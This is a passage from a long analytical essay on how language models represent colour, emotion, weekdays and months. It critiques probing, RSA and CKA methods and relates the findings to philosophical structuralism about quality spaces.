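Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe that labelled parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The probe still scored 71.2 per cent by memorising each word's label, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A more flexible probe scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Abdou and colleagues instead shuffled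 the CIELAB codes among the chips as their control.

| | RSA | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that count | all of them, as they stand | whichever ones help, with fitted weights |
| Kind of match it tests for | agreement of the full distances | projection match |
| Best result for BERT in controlled sentences | 0.24 (correlation) | 0.76 (selectivity) |

The two scores are on different scales, so we can't say the probe did three times better. But we would expect this contrast if colour structure occupied a small part of BERT's representation. Of BERT's dimensions, which number at least 768, about 10 explained some 40 per cent of the variance, and 30 to 40 explained about 70 per cent. The 30 to 40 dimensions are presumably individual units. They can't be independent directions among the chips, because weighted means of 18 vectors can vary in at most 17 directions.

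### How easily a probe can succeed

The limit of 17 suggests a different explanation for the probe's success. Abdou and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but it follows from how they built the chip vectors.

As with the four hues in the opening example, a linear map with a constant term can send *n* points to any *n* targets if the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on) and the space has at least *n* − 1 dimensions. Eighteen colour words need 17 dimensions, and BERT has more than forty times as many. A probe could therefore place the words anywhere in colour space, including their correct positions, whatever BERT had learned about them.

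Testing on held-out items normally guards against this. But in this study the held-out items were chips, and every chip vector was a mixture of the same 18 word vectors. Write t₁ to t₁₈ for the word vectors, and p₁ to p₁₈ for the proportions of people who gave a certain chip each name. The chip's vector is

h = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + p₁₈t₁₈.

A probe multiplies this by a matrix W and adds a constant b. Since the proportions add up to 1, the result is

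Wh + b = p₁(Wt₁ + b) + p₂(Wt₂ + b) + … + p₁₈(Wt₁₈ + b).

If the word vectors are in general position, we can choose W and b so that each bracket equals any colour we like. Call these colours y₁ to y₁₈. The prediction is then

p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + p₁₈y₁₈,

and the word vectors have dropped out. What remains is a fitted colour for each word and the proportions of people who used it, which come from human naming and not from the language model. If most people call a new chip blue and some call it green, the probe will predict a colour between the two, but nearer to blue. It could do this just as well if each word's vector were a list of random numbers.

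This is useful because naming proportions are a good guide to colour. Suppose chips are spaced evenly around a hue circle and people use only four names. If everyone names each chip after the nearest hue, the best prediction of a chip's position is the average position of the chips in its quarter of the circle, which accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in position. If naming changes gradually, so that half of people call the chip midway between red and yellow "red" and half call it "yellow", the figure rises to about 99 per cent. We should expect a lower figure for the actual 330 chips, because they also differ in lightness and saturation, which colour names track less closely.

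Penalising large weights, as researchers often do to prevent overfitting, would not rule out random vectors either. Two random vectors with 768 entries are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.04 in magnitude. A probe can therefore adjust the colour it assigns to one word with little effect on the others. This may even be harder with real word vectors, which tend to be similar to one another.

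Random vectors would also do well on selectivity, because the researchers built the chip vectors out of human naming data. Shuffling the CIELAB codes among the chips destroys the relation between how people name a chip and what colour it is, so a probe on random vectors would succeed with the real codes and fail with the shuffled ones. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the representation genuinely encodes colour here, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting AI models, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes the property being probed.

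A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would give each *word* a random colour and each chip the corresponding mixture of random colours. A probe could fit that control perfectly, because it can choose the 18 colours, so selectivity would be zero or below. That result wouldn't show that BERT lacks colour structure either. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 critique of control tasks, points out that the best model for a control task simply memorises it, and memorising 18 words is very easy. The better comparison would replace the word vectors with random vectors, a baseline that Hewitt and Liang regard as complementary to selectivity. Abdou and colleagues don't report one.

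The reported baselines from simpler models had selectivities of 0.70 to 0.72, against 0.76 for BERT. These baselines used vectors from a table of how often words occur together, and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. The results fit the derivation, which implies that the choice of vectors should matter little, but they also fit the idea that word co-occurrence carries real information about colour. If random vectors also scored about 0.7, only the last few hundredths could be attributed to the language models. If they scored much lower, the derivation would be missing something important about how the probe works in practice.

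Random vectors are less likely to score well on RSA. For 18 words, they all lie about the same distance apart, so their distances would have almost no correlation with CIELAB distances. Distances between chips would correlate somewhat better, because chips with similar names have similar mixtures. The RSA score, which is the lower of the two, is therefore better evidence of how BERT arranges colours, and it suggests a weak resemblance to CIELAB.

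### Leaving out a whole colour word

One could test whether the word vectors themselves contain the order of the colours by fitting the probe without any chip that people called "purple", then seeing where it places the word "purple". A random vector for "purple" would be nearly perpendicular to all the others, so the probe would place it near the average colour. If the model's vector for "purple" lay between those for "red" and "blue" in the directions that carry hue, the probe might place it correctly. Brouwer and Heeger used the same principle in their test with omitted colours, where they could locate a missing hue in V4 from its neighbours.

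Random vectors fail tests of this kind in other domains. *On the Learnability of Concepts* (2020) describes training a linear classifier on half the words in a themed list and testing it on the other half, along with words from outside the list. With random vectors, the classifier performed at chance on every list.

Word vectors from ordinary text do better than random ones, so they are a useful second baseline. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran several published probing studies with static vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every sentence. These vectors, averaged over the words in a place's name, predicted its coordinates with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.50 to 0.59, without any network processing the name. The language model Llama-2 had reached 0.88 to 0.91. Where Barenholtz could examine the language models' advantage, it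 lay mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century, rather than in ordering them within those groups. He also held out whole continents, because a random split tests only new items from familiar groups. This problem is extreme when training and test chips share the same 18 colour names.

With 18 words, such a test would yield only 18 predictions, each from a probe fitted to 17 words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) includes a version of the colour study that doesn't use a linear probe, because linear regression distorts distances and easily overfits with so few samples. The same filter on the naming data left 20 words in this version, not 18. The paper applies multidimensional scaling to the distances between the words' vectors, then rotates, shifts, rescales and if necessary flips the resulting three-dimensional map to fit CIELAB. Apart from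 the flip, this requires adjusting seven numbers, whereas a linear probe from 1,024 dimensions to three coordinates has 3,075, with only 60 coordinates to fit. The paper presents its results as plots for visual comparison, so it gives no score to compare with BERT's 0.24.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick tested a language model on a part of colour space that its examples had left out, though they tested its answers and not its vectors. They investigated whether the conceptual structure that models learn from text matches the structure of the world. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), they gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired RGB codes (the red, green and blue values of a colour on a screen) with colour names. The examples came from a limited part of the spectrum and the test codes from another. *Does ChatGPT Have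 a Mind?* (2024) mentions a test on navy blue after training examples that included shades of red.

The correct name was among the model's top three answers 36 per cent of the time. The model could have memorised the pairings, since RGB codes and colour names appear together on many web pages. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the whole colour space, so that every name went with the wrong code but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model again scored 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they reassigned the names at random. This is good evidence that the model used relations among colour words, although most of its answers were still wrong. The result also resembles an inverted spectrum, because the relations were enough to extend either assignment of names to codes but not to determine which was correct.

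### Colour descriptions in several languages

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined five text-only models (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Gemma 2) and PaliGemma2, which also learns from images. These are small models, the largest having nine billion parameters, or adjustable weights.

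They used three sets of colours with known CIELAB values:

| Dataset | Items | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| MLMC | 8,521 descriptions in ten languages | plain names, such as "dark green" |
| M-ColorNames | 21,364 descriptions in six languages | figurative names, such as "garden's darkest night" |
| Munsell | 122 chips | standard colour samples |

For each description, they averaged the model's activations over all the pieces of text, separately at every layer. They then compared the similarities among these averages with similarities in CIELAB, using a version of CKA that gives extra weight to pairs that are close together. They also compared descriptions of matching colours across languages.

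The models' agreement with CIELAB was weak, mostly between 0 and 0.2. It was highest in the early layers and fell by about 80 per cent by the last layer. Agreement between languages was much higher, from about 0.15 to 0.7, though it also declined with depth. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models share a geometry of colour *language* across languages, not a geometry of colour perception. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that agreement with human perception also rises and falls between layers in other perceptual domains.

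CIELAB coordinates scored high in the same analysis, and shuffled or random representations scored near zero, so the agreement with CIELAB was not an artefact of the method. The Munsell chips scored higher than the descriptions partly because there were so few of them. When Loyola and colleagues cut the English MLMC descriptions to 122 as well, the text-only models' peak scores rose to between 0.20 and 0.26.

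The wording of a description mattered more. English descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "red" or "green", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, well above the headline range. Descriptions without one, such as "dull teal", peaked at only 0.07 to 0.10. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the peak for descriptions with basic terms came at layer 0, before the model processes the words in context. At that layer, the representation of "dark green" is the average of the fixed vectors for its pieces. These results suggest that much of the agreement is already present in the word vectors, as Barenholtz found for places and dates, although Loyola and colleagues describe it as peaking in early to intermediate layers.

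The high agreement between languages may also have causes unrelated to hue, because the same model processes both languages' descriptions of a colour. The two vectors will be similar if both descriptions include a word for "dark", or if one language borrows the other's term, as when a Portuguese speaker described a colour as "navy". Shared wording can't raise the descriptions' agreement with CIELAB in this way, so some of the gap between the two sets of scores may come from surrounding dimensions that the languages share.

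Although PaliGemma2 has learned from pictures of coloured things, its agreement between languages fell from 0.56 at layer 0 to 0.34 at the last layer. Similarly, the smaller Gemma's fell from 0.60 to 0.30. Loyola and colleagues say that models with visual training can deviate from the pattern, but their tabulated results show no clear case of it. They leave open whether visual training makes the colour geometry more human.

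### Accurate classification with weak alignment

Loyola and colleagues also trained linear probes on six colour tasks. A probe on Mistral's layer 6 activations sorted MLMC descriptions into warm and cool colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Llama reached 95.0 per cent at layer 4, and Qwen 90.8 per cent at layer 2. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The same models' similarity to CIELAB rarely exceeds 0.2.

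The two results are compatible partly because a probe can sort colours into warm and cool using one direction that separates the two groups, regardless of the order of hues within each group. The probe could also learn from other descriptions that "green" is a cool colour, whatever vector the model gives to "green", unless the researchers hold out every description that contains the word. Barenholtz's static vectors likewise performed best at coarse sorting.

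Even a perfect probe for the full hue circle could go with a low CKA. Suppose that a hue circle has a variance of v along each of its two directions, and that a model adds k surrounding directions, each with a variance of w and unrelated to hue. The linear CKA between the model's representation and the hue circle alone is then

1 / √(1 + kw² / (2v²)).

For the four hues with alternating third coordinates, this gives the 0.30 found earlier. The score falls to 0.2 when kw² is 48 times v². This happens, for example, if 48 surrounding directions each vary as much as a hue direction, so that the circle holds 4 per cent of the total variance. It also happens if a single surrounding direction has about seven times the variance of a hue direction, in which case the circle holds 22 per cent. A linear probe would recover the circle exactly in both cases.

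Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give a more general explanation. They consider fitting the best linear readout to both representations for every quantity one might predict from a set of items, such as hue or the length or tone of a description. Linear CKA is the average agreement between these readouts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A probe for warm and cool colours tests only one of these quantities, so it can succeed even if the two representations agree on very little else.

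*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating some features can also push CKA towards zero, even when two networks share everything that matters for a task. Duplication alone can't explain the scores near 0.2 here. If colours are equally spread along CIELAB's three axes, a model that contains only those axes cannot score below 1/√3, or about 0.58, on linear CKA, however many times it duplicates one of them. The lower scores therefore suggest that the models either represent a good deal besides colour or have lost some of the colour structure.

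Loyola and colleagues' measure of effective rank may help to distinguish these. Effective rank is high when a representation varies by similar amounts in many directions and low when a few directions dominate. In one normalised form, it is 1 for four equal directions and about 0.12 if one direction has 97 per cent of the variation and the others have 1 per cent each. Across layers, effective rank rose and fell with the alignment scores, with correlations between 0.76 and nearly 1. Loyola and colleagues infer that the last layers compress the representation and lose fine distinctions. However, a few dominant directions would lower CKA even if the colour structure in the other directions were unchanged. The probes' falling accuracy in later layers is better evidence that the models lose some of that structure, or at least make it harder to extract.

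The evidence that alignment with CIELAB predicts performance is weaker than the headline figures suggest. For Llama on the figurative descriptions, warm–cool accuracy correlated with CKA across layers, with a coefficient of 0.70. But Loyola and colleagues calculated 120 such correlations across several measures, tasks and models, and only 15 were significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5 per cent threshold. They also say that Mistral's accuracy and alignment both peaked at layer 6, but their tables show alignment peaking at layer 0.

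A structuralist who treats the full distance between activations as the counterpart of similarity should conclude that none of these models has a colour space much like ours. One who looks only at a subspace could disagree, but the success of a probe fitted to CIELAB gives no independent reason for choosing that subspace. The low scores don't entirely distinguish language models from brains, because a whole-pattern measure would probably give a low score in visual cortex too, although noise may cause much of that.

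### Asking a model to rate colours

Another approach is to ask a model how similar two colours are, which is how researchers obtain human quality spaces. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models. They had each model rate the dissimilarity of all 4,278 pairs of 93 colours from 0 to 7, five times over, and averaged the ratings. The colours were identified by hex codes, which are six-character versions of RGB codes. They compared the results with ratings of the same colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness.

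They first correlated the tables of ratings. As with the colour-sorting networks, a high correlation might reflect only broad categories, and Kawakita and colleagues mention a case where a correlation of 0.95 concealed a complete lack of correspondence between individual items. So they also removed the labels and had an algorithm match the colours by their distances alone. It searches for a pairing that makes the sum of

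(distance between i and j in one table − distance between their partners in the other)²

as small as possible over all pairs. They then restored the labels and counted how many colours the algorithm had paired with themselves.

| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4 per cent |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3 per cent |
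| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8 per cent |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4 per cent |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5 per cent |

Random matching would get about 1.1 per cent right. GPT-4's correlation is only slightly higher than CIELAB's, but its matching rate is more than twenty times as high. A low rate can occur even when two spaces are similar, because in a space nearly as regular as the circle of four hues, a small discrepancy could make the algorithm prefer a rotated or reversed match. A high rate is more informative, because it means that the distances are irregular enough to identify almost every colour and that GPT-4's ratings have the same irregularities as people's. This is the condition in Kleiner's test for structuralism, at least for these 93 colours.

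The earlier studies used CIELAB to represent human colour structure, but people's ratings of these 93 colours agree with it only moderately. A language model could therefore score low against CIELAB partly because CIELAB is an imperfect measure of how people see colours. Researchers could test this by comparing the models' activations directly with people's ratings.

Even setting aside the differences between the models, Kawakita and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the weak alignment inside language models. A rating is a single number given in answer to a question about colour, so it leaves out anything in the model's activations that doesn't affect the answer, such as the spelling of a colour code or the language of the prompt. Human ratings also leave out most of what happens in the brain, so comparing the two sets of ratings treats humans and models alike. Comparing CIELAB with raw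 activations doesn't, because only the human side has been reduced to colour.

The reduction is also better justified than the one a probe makes. Researchers who fit a probe to CIELAB choose the dimensions that produce the human answer. When GPT-4 rates two colours, its own later processing determines which parts of its activations affect the rating. This is closer to the reason given earlier for singling out a subspace, that later stages use it.

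The ratings still do not show that GPT-4 represents colours internally with the same distances between them as people do. Hex codes contain the red, green and blue values, so a model could calculate an answer from them, as a blind colour scientist could from memorised coordinates. Kawakita and colleagues think the models were not simply using RGB or CIELAB, because neither space matched people's ratings nearly as well as GPT-4 did. But GPT-4 could have combined such a calculation with what it had learned about how people describe colours. Its training may also have included images. A version given colour patches matched people slightly less well than the one given hex codes. Kawakita and colleagues say that GPT-4's internal representation of colour remains unknown, because they had no access to its activations.

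In the table, GPT-4's ratings are closer to those of people with typical colour vision than colour-blind participants' ratings are, although the colour-blind participants saw the colours and GPT-4 received only codes. If a match in ratings were enough for shared experience, there would be a stronger case that GPT-4 shares typical colour experience than that colour-blind people do. A structuralist can again reply that the relations have to hold among experiences, and ratings don't show whether there are any. But that reply also rules out using the 91.4 per cent as evidence that GPT-4 has colour experience.

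## Circles for hue, emotion and weekdays inside one model

A language model learns about colours, emotions, tastes, musical notes and the days of the week from text, and handles them all with the same weights. Researchers have found that a model's representations of several of these domains have nearly the same shape. If a model contains one circle for hues and another for emotions, something besides the shape has to determine which circle represents which domain.

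### Four domains, layer by layer

*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, by Simardeep Singh and Paras Chopra, compares four domains in four small open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each item went into a very short prompt. Colours appeared as hex codes, pitches as frequencies in hertz, and tastes as substances such as quinine. For emotions, the prompt was a request to describe a person feeling the emotion.

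Singh and Chopra took the activations for the last piece of the prompt at every layer. They measured the distance between two items as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activations, then used MDS to map the items in two dimensions. The human data on colour, pitch and taste came from similarity judgements and from records of which items people confuse. For emotion, they calculated distances from people's ratings of words for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how activated) and dominance (how much in control). Nobody had judged how similar two emotions feel, so the emotion map is not a quality space in the usual sense.

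The match with the human data was generally weak in early layers, strongest in intermediate ones and weaker again towards the end. Colours formed a circle that was clearest in the early to middle layers, although in the Qwen model the match briefly recovered in later layers. The emotion structure weakened less in the later layers. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) also found a low-dimensional emotion structure that was stable across layers and generalised to datasets in five languages.

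Pitches formed an arc, which keeps only their order from low to high. People also hear notes an octave apart as alike, which is why Shepard drew pitch as a helix. Since the prompts gave frequencies as numbers, a model could produce the arc just by putting numbers in order. The colour prompts have a similar weakness. The models' continuations of the code for a dark red included "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", almost exactly what the code specifies.

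### Why taste scores high on one measure and low on the other

Singh and Chopra scored each layer with RSA, which compared the full tables of distances, and with Procrustes alignment, which compared the two-dimensional maps. For taste, the Procrustes scores were high at the best layers but the RSA scores were low. They conclude that the models capture the overall arrangement of tastes but are less precise about individual pairs.

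The surrounding dimensions may also be responsible, because only RSA includes them. Suppose a model places eight hues evenly around a circle of radius 1. In two further dimensions, the hues go twice round a second circle, so that opposite hues coincide there, and in a fifth dimension they alternate between a high and a low value. Each extra dimension has 90 per cent of the variance of a hue dimension. Classical MDS in two dimensions will keep only the hue dimensions, because they vary most, and will recover the hue circle with a perfect Procrustes score. Over all five dimensions, however, opposite hues are 2 apart and adjacent hues are 2.05 apart, and the rank correlation with the true circle is only about 0.21.

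Singh and Chopra's version of MDS instead makes the distances on the map as close as possible to those in the table, but it is also limited to two dimensions. A simple check would be to correlate the distances within the model's two-dimensional map with those in the human map. If the correlation were high for taste, the discarded dimensions would probably be the cause of the low RSA scores, whereas a low correlation would mean that the map itself is rough.

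Chance also inflates Procrustes scores more than RSA scores, which average zero for unrelated tables. Singh and Chopra's score is 1 minus half the squared mismatch that remains after rotation. If you first scale both maps to a total spread of 1, two maps of ten unrelated points score a little under 0.4 on average, because the alignment picks the most favourable rotation.

### Emotion as a circle or a V

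The circumplex, a well-known psychological model, places emotions around a circle whose axes are valence and arousal. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for this circle in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They took short texts that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They then asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal, and fitted two directions in the activations to the ratings.

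In Llama, positions along the two directions had correlations of 0.97 with the valence ratings and 0.87 with the arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues chose the directions to fit these ratings, so this is a projection match of the kind a probe finds. Valence is nevertheless prominent, because the first principal component, the direction along which the emotions varied most, already had a correlation of 0.89 with it. No single principal component had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal. In a more demanding test, they placed 44,728 other words along the same two directions and found correlations with human ratings of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal direction accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variance in people's arousal ratings.

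They report that the emotions form a circle in this plane. To measure this, they fitted a circle and divided the points' average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The result was 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for the smaller Qwen model and 2.76 for the larger. Points spread evenly over a disc would give 2.83, so on this measure only Llama's emotions clearly form a ring, and those of the larger Qwen model could just as well fill the disc.

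*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports that emotions form a V rather than a circle, with neutral at the point and the positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Many psychologists now prefer this shape for human emotion too, because very pleasant and very unpleasant states tend to be more arousing than neutral ones. Choi and Weber trained a classifier on each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them, so emotions that were harder to tell apart counted as closer. When reduced to two dimensions, the layout matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

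The unreduced distances looked quite different. Choi and Weber calculated a participation ratio, which equals *n* when the variance is spread equally over *n* directions. For Gemma it was about 17. The 20 emotions can span at most 19 directions, so the variance was spread almost as widely as possible. The distance measure probably explains part of this. Gemma's classifiers were right more than 90 per cent of the time on average, which puts most pairs at a distance close to 1, as when each hue had an extra dimension of its own. Choi and Weber attribute the spread to noise and variation irrelevant to the task, and do not claim that the emotions form a low-dimensional structure overall.

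The valence and arousal directions also affect what a model writes. Sun and colleagues added a multiple of the valence direction to Llama's activations while it answered neutral prompts, and a separate program scored the text for pleasantness from 1 to 5. Positive multiples raised the score by 0.75 and negative ones lowered it by 0.73. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes similar work by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model made by Anthropic. The main axes of its emotion representations were also close to valence and arousal, and changing the representations altered the model's behaviour.

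### Weekdays, months and what a model does with them

The clearest circles in language models represent days of the week and months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for them with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time. They grouped similar directions and looked at the activations each group could rebuild. In GPT-2, a small early language model, one group's activations for the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and another group's did the same for the months. They also found both circles in Mistral 7B.

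Weekdays can form a circle just as hues can, though few people would say that Tuesday has a felt quality, as seeing red does. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, 14 rearrangements preserve every distance between them. For 12 evenly spaced months, there are 24.

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too, so having the structure doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

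They then intervened on the circle in Llama and Mistral. They reduced the activations for the day or month to their five main components and fitted a probe that placed the items on a circle. They moved the point for one day to the position of another, replaced the rest of the activations with their average over all the problems, and let the model continue. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer's activations did. When they tried other positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle. The phrase "very early on Monday" landed nearer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did.

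These experiments show that the position on the circle can determine the answer, but they don't rule out that the surrounding dimensions normally contribute. Engels and colleagues averaged those dimensions out because the model might also convey the weekday through a backup route.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious doubt about how models use the circle. They studied problems such as "six months after August" in Llama-3.1-8B. If the model solved this by moving six steps round a circle of months, the circle should be present at the layer where it combines the month with the number. They located that step at layer 18 but found no reliable circle of months there. One appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the answer had begun to emerge.

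To find the month six months after August, the model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from a run on "6+8=" into a months problem, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from the months problem into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14 (or occasionally 114) and never a month. They traced most of the addition in one layer to 28 of its units, about 0.2 per cent. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent.

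The model adds using circles that represent numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle of period 5, the sums 1 and 6 fall on the same point, although the months they stand for, January and June, are five months apart. The model therefore solves a problem about months using relations that differ from those between the months.

The two studies tested different models, but both could be right even about a single model. Moving a point from August to October could change the answer because a later step identifies the month and looks up its number. The model would then make no use of the fact that August is next to September. Even the effect of the angle fits this account, since a lookup could assign each item a sector of the plane. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only on problems that ask for a later date. Other models might use the circle more directly, as might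 the same model when asked how far apart two months are.

### Why text produces circles

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such circles to a regularity in how often words occur together. How often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, so March and May co-occur about as often as July and September.

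The four hues show how this produces a circle. Suppose colour words had the same regularity, and make a table with an entry of s for each word with itself, a for adjacent hues and b for opposite ones. Because the entries depend only on the number of steps round the cycle, the table splits into a constant and three patterns:

- the red-green coordinate of the hue circle, with weight s − b;
- the yellow-blue coordinate, also with weight s − b;
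- the coordinate that alternates between neighbouring hues, with weight s − 2a + b.

Simple word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector, build these vectors from the strongest patterns in a table of this kind. The circle is stronger than the alternating pattern whenever adjacent hues occur together more often than opposite ones (a > b). With s = 4, a = 2 and b = 1, the circle's two coordinates each have weight 3 and the alternating coordinate has weight 1. The alternating coordinate distorted the hue distances in the opening example, so the same statistics can produce both the circle and another dimension that distorts it.

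Karkada and colleagues prove results of this kind for word embeddings and find that the predictions also fit large language models. The circle of months persisted in embeddings of moderate size even when they removed every sentence that contained two months. They attribute this to an underlying variable that controls the co-occurrences. For months, that variable could be the season, if January and February both tend to appear near words like "snow".

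If this explanation is right, circles should appear wherever words follow a cycle of this kind, whatever the words are about. A hue circle in a language model would then be good evidence about how people use colour words, but its shape would not be specific to colour.

### When two circles match

Suppose a model represents the four hues from the opening example in one plane and four emotions at the same coordinates in another. The distances between the hues are then the same as those between the emotions, and both sets get the same score from every method compared earlier. If a human hue circle matches the hue plane, it also matches the emotion plane.

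This is Chalmers's difficulty about unlabelled axes, except that here even the domain each circle represents is ambiguous. Fodor and Lepore made a similar complaint about Churchland's spaces. In practice, researchers know which circle represents colour because they put colours in the prompts, but a structuralist needs to identify it from facts about the system itself.

### Paßler and Doerig's answer

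Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, offer an answer for the brain. They begin by noting that researchers always measure quality spaces through behaviour, usually people's reports of similarity. If the structure of experience matches some neural structure, and the reports reflect the structure of experience, then that neural structure must affect the reports in a way that preserves its relations. Otherwise we could learn nothing about that neural structure from the reports. They derive four criteria from this argument.

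| Criterion | Requirement | A structure that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Changes in the structure affect later processing | The physical positions of neurons, if their connections stay the same |
| Organisation | Similar states have similar effects | A code in which one lantern means "by land" and two mean "by sea" |
| Exploitation | Later processing uses the relations between states | A colour map from which later stages take only the strongest signal |
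| Contextualisation | The structure's role in wider processing fixes what its dimensions stand for | Any two-dimensional space considered by itself |

The example for exploitation concerns a group of neurons whose activity patterns overlap more for similar colours, as Brouwer and Heeger found in V4. If the next stage has a winner-take-all mechanism, which passes on the strongest signal and silences the rest, each colour produces a single distinct signal, and the signal for orange differs as much from the signal for red as from the signal for blue. A researcher who recorded the first group would find a hue circle, but no later stage would use it. Paßler and Doerig note that other researchers have proposed such a mechanism for human colour processing, so even V4 might fail the exploitation test.

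Llama's months come close to this example. If the model converts each month to a number without using its neighbours on the circle, the calculation uses information carried by the circle but not the relations that make it a circle. On Feucht and colleagues' account, then, the circle of months passes the test of sensitivity but fails the exploitation criterion for these problems.

Paßler and Doerig imagine two equivalent two-dimensional spaces in the brain. One has a red-green axis and a yellow-blue axis, and the other has axes for valence and arousal. Nothing within either space determines which is which. The spaces differ in what feeds into them and in how later processing uses their output, for example to judge colour or emotion. Reconnecting the two groups of neurons appropriately could make them swap roles.

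They use this to argue against the local view Fleming and Shea describe, that connections within a sensory area are enough to implement a quality space. They also reject the view that experience depends on copying local patterns into a workspace available to the whole brain, because copying an ambiguous pattern leaves it ambiguous.

### Whether use brings in the surrounding dimensions

Use gives us a reason to ignore some dimensions. Suppose later processing compares two colours only after applying a linear map W to their activations. The distance that matters is then

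D(a, b) = ‖W f(a) − W f(b)‖,

where f(a) is the full activation for colour a. Take the four hues with alternating third coordinates. If W drops the third coordinate, the distances follow the human order, and if W keeps it, they reverse that order. The activations are the same in both cases, so whether the surrounding dimension spoils the match depends on W. Unlike the linear map in a probe, W belongs to the system.

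This works well as long as there is one W. In a language model, many later components read the same activations, and different questions can bring out different structures. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In all but one model, a linear map from the main components of the activations recovered the objects' positions on the sphere of the night sky, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. When the prompts instead asked about, for example, an object's age or who discovered it, the sphere was much weaker and no longer appeared among the eight main components.

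They leave open what the sphere is for, since the models have far more accurate information about the stars' coordinates than the sphere contains. The sphere changes with the prompt, which suggests that a hue circle might also be prominent when a model compares colours and faint when it writes about the price of paint. There would then be no single set of surrounding dimensions to include or exclude. The problem may also arise in people, in a milder form, since naming colours brought activity patterns for colours of the same category closer together in V4.

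Paßler and Doerig could reply that the relevant use is the one that produces similarity reports, because researchers build quality spaces from those reports. This reply picks out one task, but it makes the exploitation criterion fairly easy to meet without colour experience. Many of Marmor's early-blind students presumably used what they knew about the relations between colours when they ranked colour names. Paßler and Doerig can accept this, since they offer the criteria as a way to rule out candidates in a conscious brain, and a structure that meets them could still lack experience.

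To distinguish the blind student from a sighted one, they would have to appeal to context, particularly signals from the eyes. Text-only language models don't receive those signals either. If the match has to include the inputs to a space, these models lack the human colour structure, however good their hue circle is. If only later processing counts, a model's context partly resembles ours, because its colour space also leads to words about colour but doesn't help it find ripe fruit.

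So the criteria let us ignore dimensions that nothing in the system uses, but they also require us to consider parts of the system outside the hue space. Paßler and Doerig don't specify how similar two contexts have to be. If the contexts had to match completely, no two people would share a colour space either, because no two people use colour in exactly the same way. As with Fink and colleagues' holism about dichromats, it seems better to allow degrees of sameness.

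### Whether relations alone could separate the circles

A strict structuralist may object that context is unnecessary. The hue circle and the emotion circle belong to the same model, so points on one circle also have distances to points on the other. Perhaps red is unusually close to anger, and blue to sadness. If we include those distances, the two circles might differ in structure.

Relations between the two circles are not enough for this, however, because distance is mutual. If red is close to anger, anger is just as close to red. When two perfect circles have the same size and centre, we can always exchange them in a way that preserves every distance, however much one plane tilts towards the other. For example, if the planes tilt so that red approaches anger and green approaches calm, we can swap red with anger, green with calm, and the other two pairs of points in the same way, without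 changing any of the distances.

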